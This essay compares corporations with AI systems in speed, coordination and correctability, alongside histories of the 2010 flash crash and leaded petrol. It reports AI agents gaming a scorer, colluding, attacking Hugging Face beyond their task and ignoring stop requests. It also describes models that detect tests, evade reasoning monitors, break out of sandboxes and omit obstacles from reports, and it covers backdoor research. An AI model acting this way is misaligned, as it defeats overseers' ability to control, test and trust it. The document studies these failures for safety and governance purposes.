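In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that AI agents can now take dangerous actions that "no human directed".

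Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already obtained their answers by cheating. But they had read that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found them, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The version that OpenAI was using made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

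This mistake is some of the best evidence that the agents were pursuing a goal. A woman who searches every room of her house for keys that are in her coat pocket is plainly trying to find them, even though she is wrong about where they are. Similarly, it is hard to explain why agents that had the right answer kept working for days unless they were trying to pass the test and were wrong about what passing required.

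The agents also divided up the work and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At the height of the attack, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in. Records published in August show that some agents had written that the attack was outside their task and arguably unauthorised. This contradicts early coverage in Fortune (2026), which suggested that the models may not have thought they were cheating.

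But the agents did not act as a single mind. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. Some dropped their own tasks to work for what they called the "swarm". A few coordinated large parts of the work, but none seems to have planned all of it. In this respect, the group resembled a semi-autonomous social system with software in place of people. Farrell and Shalizi could reasonably say that social scientists are well placed to study it.

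The evidence is limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studied a single week and relied on records the company supplied. OpenAI had also relaxed its usual safeguards and told the agents to attack software, though not Hugging Face's. The incident therefore shows what such agents can do, but not how often they would do it in ordinary work.

### How defenders could reply

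Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* objects to OpenAI's account on the grounds that a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its actions. It cites studies in which models gave plausible reasons that may have had nothing to do with how they reached an answer. This is a good reason to be careful about what the agents believed, but it matters less for what they did, because they sent the messages and damaged Hugging Face's security whether or not their reasoning was sincere.

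Shalizi argued in 2025 that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. On this view, the models may have been continuing a familiar story about hackers. But the software carried out what they wrote on real computers, and Hugging Face had to deal with a real intrusion. Anyone who accepts this explanation would also have to explain why the agents put so much effort into a scoring rule that few hacker stories would mention.

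Defenders could also say that the goal came from people, since OpenAI chose the tasks, including the impossible ones, and had trained its models by rewarding success. On this view, the incident was another case of gaming a target, like the English ambulance services that altered their response times. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't place AI with the lossy summaries, as Farrell and Shalizi do. In the ambulance services, the lossy summary was the response-time figure. The AI systems in July 2026 acted, or tried to act, like the people who altered that figure, and those people were agents.

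A safer reply is to narrow the claim. Farrell and colleagues were writing about the large models of early 2025, treated robots and other "more agentive systems" separately, and accepted that an artificial system might one day have the capacities of an intelligent agent. They could therefore say that a language model is a summary and that OpenAI had built something else out of it. This keeps the classification but weakens their advice to stop debating AI as if it were an agent. If developers can turn the summary into an agent by adding tools and a task, people who want to know how the finished system will behave still need that debate.

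### Predictions that would separate the two views

An experimenter could repeat the test safely and tell half of the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents are trying to pass, those told this should stop once they have the answer, while the rest should keep looking for ways to satisfy the check. If the models are only continuing a familiar kind of text, what they are told about the scorer should affect them less than the style of the instructions. The experimenter could vary the wording and the scoring rule separately to see which has the larger effect. This is close to the causal test of agency that Kenton and colleagues proposed.

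The two views also differ on how well AI systems should handle unfamiliar problems. A summary should be least reliable where its source material is thin, so a system built on one should perform poorly on new problems. In July, the agents found and combined security flaws that nobody had reported, which counts against this prediction. But an attack on software either works or fails, so the agents could quickly learn from their errors. Success at a task with slower and vaguer feedback, such as running a small charity for a year, would be stronger evidence of agency.

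OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. If rewards can make models seek out such methods in settings unlike those they trained in, describing models as summaries of human writing will explain less and less of their behaviour.

Government auditors could check who benefits from errors in AI reports. If the AI only summarises documents, the errors should mostly be accidents or favour the officials who supplied them. If it is an agent, some errors may benefit no official, such as those that hide the system's own failures. The agents in July were already looking for ways to disguise how they had obtained their answers. An auditor could give a reporting system accurate files that include a record of its own mistakes, and check whether its report includes them.

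## Speed, copying and coherence in institutions and in AI systems

Two systems can both be agents and still differ greatly in what they can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that a superintelligent machine could kill everyone, makes this point about companies in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He accepts that a corporation can reason about the world, understand people and deceive them, because its staff can, but he denies that this makes it a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's. He contrasts corporations with a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Much of what he attributes to this AI is a projection, so it also helps to compare companies with the AI systems that existed at the end of 2026.

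### Why a company can design an airliner but not master Go

Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. One team works on the wings and another on the engines, and each engineer mainly needs to know how her part has to fit the others.

Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory, can't be divided up this way. The value of a stone in one corner can depend on the rest of the board, so someone has to judge the whole position. Yudkowsky thinks a company the size of Microsoft would probably have lost to the world Go champion in 2010. It could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but thousands of weaker colleagues would have added little. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee.

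Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, used a simple model to show why extra people help so little. In the model, each person suggests one idea and the company uses the best. The quality of an idea averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas fall between 80 and 120. The table shows the quality of the best idea for groups of different sizes, calculated with the standard formula.

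| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 10,000 | 177 |

The first nine extra people add 31 points, and the last 9,000 add only 12. Miles reports smaller gains from his own simulation, about 25 percent for 100 people and 35 percent for 1,000, but returns diminish in both cases.

Miles thinks even this model overestimates companies, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and someone has to recognise the best one. If a manager's errors in judging ideas vary as much as the ideas do, the one she picks from 100 will average 135 instead of 150. He gives an example from 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A commentator thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake, but that move more or less won the game. If an employee had suggested it at a company playing Go, his managers would almost certainly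 have rejected it.

### Kasparov against the world

Yudkowsky and Miles cite a chess game from 1999. Garry Kasparov, whom most people regarded as the world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each of their moves. Each pair of moves took two days, including 12 hours for a panel of young experts to write recommendations and 18 hours for discussion and voting. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

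The crowd came closer to a draw than this suggests. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old on the panel, collected suggestions from the message board and recorded which moves other players had refuted. Strong Russian players sent her their ideas, and some voters used chess programs. The crowd followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, at which point correct play would have led to a draw. On move 54 it followed her again and ended up in a losing position. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, and admitted that he had read his opponents' discussions.

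In a later game, in 2024, about 70,000 people played as a team against the former champion Viswanathan Anand and lost. In May 2025, more than 143,000 held Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, to a draw in 32 moves, as TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. Some of them may have consulted chess programs, which were much stronger than Carlsen by then. Carlsen had also drawn with a crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and beaten one in 2014, according to Paul in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*. None of these crowds won, but the draws suggest that a well-organised crowd can play nearly as well as a champion.

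### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and is best at work they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, much as human reasoning is beyond other animals.

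The introductory website AISafety.info describes corporations as closest to collective superintelligence, a term Bostrom reserved for systems much more powerful than any existing organisation. A company can't write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have discovered general relativity, as Einstein did. One reader replied that clever enough organisation might overcome these limits, because many people working together could reproduce the thinking of a greater mind. Krush's record of refuted moves was perhaps a small step in that direction, but Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to combine many people's strategic skill in this way.

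### Why large organisations react slowly

Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time a single piece of work takes. A disk sent by post can deliver far more data per day than an old telephone modem, but none of the data arrives for days. A large company similarly gets a great deal done but reacts slowly.

Suppose a project takes one person 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are steps that must be done one after another. If 90 people share the rest, the project takes 11 hours, and no number of people can finish it in less than 10. A system that did everything 50 times as fast as a person would finish it alone in 2 hours.

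An organisation can sometimes react as quickly as one employee. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of a shop worker who stops a thief from taking chewing gum. Months or years earlier, the company had worked out the procedures that put her there. It responds much more slowly to situations its procedures don't cover. Miles thinks this slowness helps explain why even governments can sometimes move fast enough to control companies.

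The guide lists Bostrom's estimate that computer components work about ten million times faster than neurons. This doesn't mean an AI system thinks ten million times faster than a person, since it may need an enormous number of operations to produce one sentence. But current models can read a long document and answer questions about it before a person has finished the first page.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

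A market can react as fast as its traders do, and by 2010 many of the traders in American markets were programs. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May that year, when prices were already unusually unstable, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about 4.1 billion dollars.

The company used a program set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Heavy trading often means there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean people are panicking. If alarmed traders pushed the volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program's target would rise from 1,800 contracts a minute to 3,600.

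Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated what followed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes their official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Other traders, including some very fast programs, absorbed the first sales. By 2:45:28, the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, the price had fallen 5.1 percent, and outstanding offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the level at the start of the day.

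The last part of the fall was too fast for a person to react. The price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Duffy's (2010) Senate testimony for CME, which ran the exchange. That was more than a fifth of the whole decline. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover.

Elsewhere, the disruption lasted longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices had returned to reasonable levels.

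Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash of May 2010 but made it worse. When a price was about to fall, these programs sold to the last few buyers at the old price before slower traders could. In calm conditions, this only speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds, but during the crash it helped to use up the few buyers who were left. According to Encyclopedia.pub, American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, in 2015 with fraud and market manipulation, including the use of programs to place deceptive orders. He had placed thousands of such orders just before the crash.

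None of the programs had to be intelligent to cause this harm, and nobody chose it. The rice crisis developed in a similar way, but over several months. The flash crash took 36 minutes, and the regulators did not publish their full explanation until 30 September. Miles assumes for simplicity that corporations don't use AI. The crash suggests that this leaves out an important case, because an institution can lose the protection of being slow once machines do enough of its work.

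### How long a task AI systems can complete

METR measures AI models by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Claude Mythos Preview later reached about 16 hours, the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

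These estimates are rough. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee also points out that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real work often involves other people and changing goals.

Completing a task half the time is also a low standard. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 percent success rate on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, but the task length falls to 27 minutes for 80 percent success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If nobody catches mistakes, a project of ten tasks in a row, each with an 80 percent chance of success, succeeds about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). An agent that checks its own work will do better, as will a company whose staff check one another's.

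Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on such tests greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. It cites OpenAI's data on work inside the company, where the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. The test results are therefore good evidence of rapid progress on well-defined tasks, but weaker evidence that an AI system could run a long project alone.

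### Copies of a model do not form one mind

A company that wants a thousand more engineers has to find, hire and train them, but an AI developer with enough computers can run a thousand more copies of a model, each starting with the same skills. *Superintelligence 5* notes that copies could also have closely matching goals, and Yudkowsky imagines them cooperating perfectly.

People in a company do not cooperate perfectly, partly because they have lives outside it. An executive may turn down a profitable scheme because she fears prosecution. Yudkowsky points out that even if a company could gain by murdering a rival's chief executive, the people who took the greatest risks would not receive all the benefits. He grants that some companies, such as tobacco firms, have at times behaved like psychopaths, but he thinks their staff would still balk at a plan to turn everyone, including themselves,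 into paperclips.

The AI agents of 2026 also had trouble cooperating, and those that attacked Hugging Face in July often got in one another's way. Copies of a model can pursue different aims because each has its own instructions and record of what has happened so far. If Hägele and colleagues are right that models become less coherent the longer they reason, even one copy may lose track of its aim during a long task.

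In this respect, current AI systems are more like companies than like a paperclip maximiser. That is only partly reassuring, since the July agents broke into a real company's systems despite their confusion.

### Self-improvement

A corporation can train its staff and adopt better methods, but it can't redesign the brains that do most of its thinking. Yudkowsky adds that few companies try even modest improvements, such as internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions like whether a product will be ready on time. He suggests that most companies avoid these markets because the results often embarrass overconfident managers.

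AI developers already use their models to help build new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, based on ratings made by its own models. By then, the company had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

METR gave a higher estimate in November, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the pace in October at nearly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index, METR's figure was 1.9, higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5, because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

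METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the pace has doubled, this suggests it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that the models mainly assist researchers and do not yet make most of their contributions independently.

In informal polls, some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even a real twelvefold gain on some tasks could produce a much smaller gain overall. If AI sped up half of the work on a project 12 times and left the other half unchanged, the project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

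Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The company said this evidence could help other developers move faster. The index may also exaggerate progress, since it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing people, less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that finding.

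An earlier METR test gives some reason for doubt. Volunteers had cut the training time of a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR asked six AI models to cut it further. METR estimated that each further 1 percent took about $2,500 worth of human work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1 and 1.5 percent. Even the best model was better value than human work only on budgets of up to $3,300. Developers have since released stronger models, which might do better.

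### Rivals, money and force

A corporation deals with competitors, governments and trading partners, all of which depend on people who think about as fast as its own staff. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that improves itself quickly could escape these limits. Suppose one AI project is two months ahead of the next, and its AI begins to do research 100 times as fast as people did. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have done as much research as people would have done in 200 months, or nearly 17 years. If its AI were only twice as fast, it would have done four months' worth. At the end of 2026, several developers had models of broadly similar ability, so none appeared to have a lead as large as the one in the first case.

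Yudkowsky also expects a superintelligent AI to overcome its initial lack of money and weapons, for example by designing its own organisms or manipulating people with superhuman skill. This prediction is much more speculative than the claim that AI systems and institutions differ in speed.

Large institutions have resources and legal powers that no AI system has. China's government could take grain from hungry villages, and Australia's could seize tax refunds for debts that people did not owe. An AI system can steal passwords or persuade people to help it, but it has no police force or tax office. At present, it can probably do the most damage when an institution gives it access and authority.

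The table compares institutions with AI systems and separates what AI could do at the end of 2026 from what writers such as Yudkowsky project.

| Property | Institution | AI system at the end of 2026 | Projected only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | Far better than one person if the work divides up | About 1,200 agents in one test, poorly coordinated | Any number of copies that cooperate perfectly |
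| Speed of a single decision | Usually slower than one member | Seconds or minutes for many short tasks | Too fast for people or companies to react |
| Strategic skill | Seldom better than its best member | Superhuman at chess and Go, unreliable on long projects | Plans that no human has imagined |
| Coherence of aims | Limited by members' own interests | Limited by confusion and differing instructions | One goal pursued without compromise |
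| Self-improvement | Better methods and staff, but the same human brains | Helps developers, with one company's pace perhaps doubled | Rapid improvement without people |
| Rivals | Many of similar strength | Several models of similar ability | A lead that no rival can close |
| Resources and force | Money and legal rights, plus police and armies for states | Whatever people provide or the system can steal | Enough new technology to overpower everyone else |

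## How institutions and AI systems are corrected or stopped

A powerful or fast system is less dangerous if people can correct it in time. They have to notice the harm, trace it to a cause, impose a measure that changes the system, such as a fine or a new rule, and keep that measure in force when the people it disadvantages push back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Information may arrive late, decision-makers may be too rigid to respond, and an intervention may come at the wrong time or be too weak to work.

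### Levers on institutions

| Lever | How it corrects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Makes the harm expensive | Opponents get it lowered or repealed |
| Liability | Makes a firm pay its victims | Damages come late or are smaller than the gain |
| Prosecution | Punishes the firm or its managers | The firm seems too important to convict |
| Bankruptcy | Closes a firm that cannot pay | Profitable harm continues |
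| Elections | Replace the government | Voters decide on many issues at once |
| Courts | Stop unlawful conduct | Somebody has to sue, and may win only her own case |

A tax on pollution lasts only as long as politicians support it. Australia began charging large emitters for carbon dioxide in July 2012. The opposition campaigned against the charge, won the September 2013 election and repealed the charge in July 2014. Liability worked badly against DuPont, whose largest settlement with its neighbours came 33 years after it decided to go on polluting.

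Prosecuting a large company can destroy it, and fear of the wider damage can make prosecutors reluctant to charge one. In 2002, an American jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice. The firm, which had about 85,000 employees, soon stopped auditing, and little of it remained when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. In 2012, the bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop drug traffickers from laundering at least $881 million. The Department of Justice let it pay about $1.9 billion instead of prosecuting it. Congressional staff later found that senior officials had worried that a prosecution would harm the financial system.

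Bankruptcy closes firms that lose money, whether or not they do any harm. A solvent company can also try to use bankruptcy to limit its liability in lawsuits. In 2021, Johnson & Johnson moved tens of thousands of claims that its talcum powder caused cancer into a new subsidiary, which promptly filed for bankruptcy. Judges rejected this attempt and two later ones, but the third rejection came only in 2025.

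Elections are a blunt way to correct a single policy. When Australian voters re-elected the government in May 2019, the press had been reporting false debts from the Robodebt scheme for more than two years. A court case ended the scheme six months later. The 2022 election did help establish what had happened, because the new government set up a Royal Commission to investigate.

### Leaded petrol, 1921–2021

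In December 1921, Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Doctors already knew lead was poisonous, and a scientist in the US Public Health Service warned about the additive in 1922. In October 1924, five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died, and dozens more fell ill.

Sales stopped for some months while the government investigated. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. A government committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It asked for further research, but an industry-funded laboratory did most of that research for the next four decades. Its director, Robert Kehoe, maintained that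 the lead in ordinary people's bodies was natural and harmless.

The geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973. Manufacturers sued, and a court upheld the limits in 1976. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers began fitting in 1975 to control other pollutants, so new cars needed unleaded fuel anyway. Between 1976 and 1980, the use of lead in petrol fell by about half and the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent, which made the cause much harder to dispute. In 1986 the EPA cut the limit by another 91 percent, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles followed in 1996.

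Manufacturers went on selling the additive elsewhere. One of the last, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep its sales going. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small propeller planes still burn leaded fuel.

The first national limits in the United States came 51 years after the first official warning. The American ban followed 23 years later, and the last country stopped using the additive 25 years after that. People noticed almost immediately that the additive was dangerous, but tracing its effects on the general public took decades, largely because the companies that sold it also paid for the research.

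Leaded petrol did enormous harm in the meantime, though estimates of it are rough. In 2022, Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that it had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points each and almost 6 for people born in the late 1960s. They had to estimate exposure for the years before national blood surveys began. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, a figure extrapolated from limited data. Even a tenth of that would mean 120,000 deaths for each year of delay.

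### Levers on an AI model

Developers can act on an AI model much more directly than a government can act on an industry. They can retrain it, which changes its weights, or rewrite the standing instructions it receives before each task. They can limit which tools it can use and who can use it, or shut it down. They can also search its internal activity for patterns that accompany behaviours such as deception.

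Some of these methods work within days. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had started to flatter them and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. Nobody could have returned the petrol industry to its 1920 state in this way. But the correction still depended on users noticing the problem, which OpenAI's own tests had missed.

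A model is a file, so a tester can make a thousand copies, change one thing in each and compare what they do. The tester can also repeat a question to a copy that has no record of having been asked it before. Investigators could do neither with the department that ran Robodebt. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team that could not examine the model's weights or training data.

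### When tests mislead and copies escape

If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 3,000 independent tests is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so testers would probably catch it. But if the model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of a test, even three million tests would reveal no misbehaviour.

Regulators can miss a fault when a system behaves differently under test. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers measured the exhaust during ordinary driving and found that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. An AI system can develop the same pattern without anyone programming it, and retraining may not remove it. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code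 when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one form of training made the model better at hiding it.

OpenAI's results from 2026 are hard to interpret for this reason. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an older model did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and the new one 0 percent. This could be a real improvement, or the new model may have recognised what the test was for. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Watching the model in ordinary use, as the researchers did with the diesels, may not settle the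 question, because OpenAI also found that this later model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

Correcting or stopping an AI model requires somebody to control it. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and neither a recall nor a shutdown will reach it. A stolen copy would also be out of reach. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions a version of one of OpenAI's published models from which users have removed most of the safeguards.

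### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The company that built a leading AI model holds most of the power to correct or stop it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Correcting the model therefore depends on a corporation, which is subject to the usual corporate incentives.

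OpenAI itself decided on the pauses of 2026, but governments can also overrule a company within their territory. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it made changes.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that missed stricter security rules | Release of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September |
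| 18 August | Announced a pause in some training of its latest models | Its largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| 20 September | Paused training of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

The first pause came when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives Astra's abilities and the July attack as reasons. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes as the ability to find and exploit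 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards, so the pause changed how the model was released but delayed it only briefly.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training, this time without internet access.

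Outsiders could not confirm that all the repairs had worked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

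OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The model it updated had scored 0 percent for exceeding its target, so either the improvement did not last or the test had missed part of the problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault similar to one that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

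Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing shows what a longer delay might have cost OpenAI, though it doesn't prove that commercial pressure shortened the delay. OpenAI responded far faster than the petrol industry did, and at some expense to itself, but it alone decided when the danger had passed.

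### Legal entities for AI agents

Courts can impose liability only if they know whom to hold responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone asking an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use that connection.

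One proposal is the "A-corp", a legal person like a company, owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. An agent could act for an A-corp only by presenting its digital certificate, which would let investigators trace the action to an owner. The law would require agents to register before doing anything economically significant, and businesses to check the certificates, much as banks must verify their customers' identities.

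Arbel and colleagues also hope to deter the agents themselves. An A-corp would own the money and computing power that its agents needed to pursue their goals, whatever those were. A court could take these away, so the agents in charge would have a reason to avoid causing harm and to delegate only to agents that shared their goals. A-corps that delegated to the wrong agents would run out of money and disappear.

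This assumes that the agents plan far enough ahead to care about losing resources. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the prospect of a fine months later would probably not have stopped them. Weeding out badly run A-corps could also be slow, as it is with companies.

One objection is that the proposal treats software as if it had desires and fears. Arbel and colleagues reply that the proposal only requires predicting behaviour, and that a goal-directed system will tend to avoid whatever interferes with its goal. Another objection is that an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to misbehave, and that an A-corp would help it gain that strength. They reply that courts could see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that agents with a legal way to pursue their goals would have less to gain by going rogue. Confiscation works if a court can still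 reach the assets, but this reply is less reassuring about an agent that has already moved them.

*From Slaves to Synths?* raises the separate worry that people would hide behind artificial persons. The maker of a self-driving car could argue that the car should pay for an accident, even though the car owns nothing. A-corps partly address this worry because each would have a known owner, who could be held responsible for harm she could reasonably have prevented. But she could still put dangerous work into an A-corp with few assets, just as the paint company could put its cheap tanks into a subsidiary.

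*From Slaves to Synths?* favors strengthening existing law, with strict duties of oversight and a requirement to set money aside for possible harm. A register could also link AI agents to their owners without creating a new legal person. The case for A-corps therefore depends mainly on whether penalties would change what AI agents do, and the argument that they would is so far mostly theoretical.

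### Pinter on market prices

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether markets could restrain misaligned AI without courts or regulators. In his model, each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which can use it for productive work or divert some to raising a score that is worthless to the firm's owner, for example by passing software tests without writing software that works. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score, and the owner cannot dictate how it divides the capacity.

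If agents everywhere divert more computing away from useful work, firms have less useful computing for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing more profitable, so an agent that diverts still more gives up more profit than before, and the market thereby discourages further diversion.

A shared danger can undo this. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm, such as an attack that spreads through common systems. The disaster would destroy profits but not the agents' scores. As the disaster becomes more likely, productive work is worth less to an agent, so the agent diverts more.

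In one of Pinter's examples, the disaster would destroy 99 percent of output. The table applies his formulas to two outcomes that are both possible with the same agents and technology.

| | Little diversion | Heavy diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Profit from a further unit of useful computing, without a disaster | 0.205 | 1.05 |
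| The same profit, allowing for the chance of disaster | 0.177 | 0.024 |
| Gain in score from a further diverted unit | 0.177 | 0.024 |

The last two rows match in each column, so no agent gains by changing what it does. Falling wages and scarce computing make useful work about five times as profitable in the second column, but the near-certain disaster removes about 98 percent of that profit. The outcome depends on what the agents expect one another to do. The model also allows a better case, in which agents care so little about their scores that they divert nothing, though their aims still differ from the owner's.

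Regulation in this model has side effects. If every firm spends more on checking its agents, useful production and wages rise, which restores some of the agents' incentive to divert. Moving a little spending from extra computing capacity to checks works better because it cuts diversion without reducing useful output. In an example with two industries, a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off in one industry and worse off in the other.

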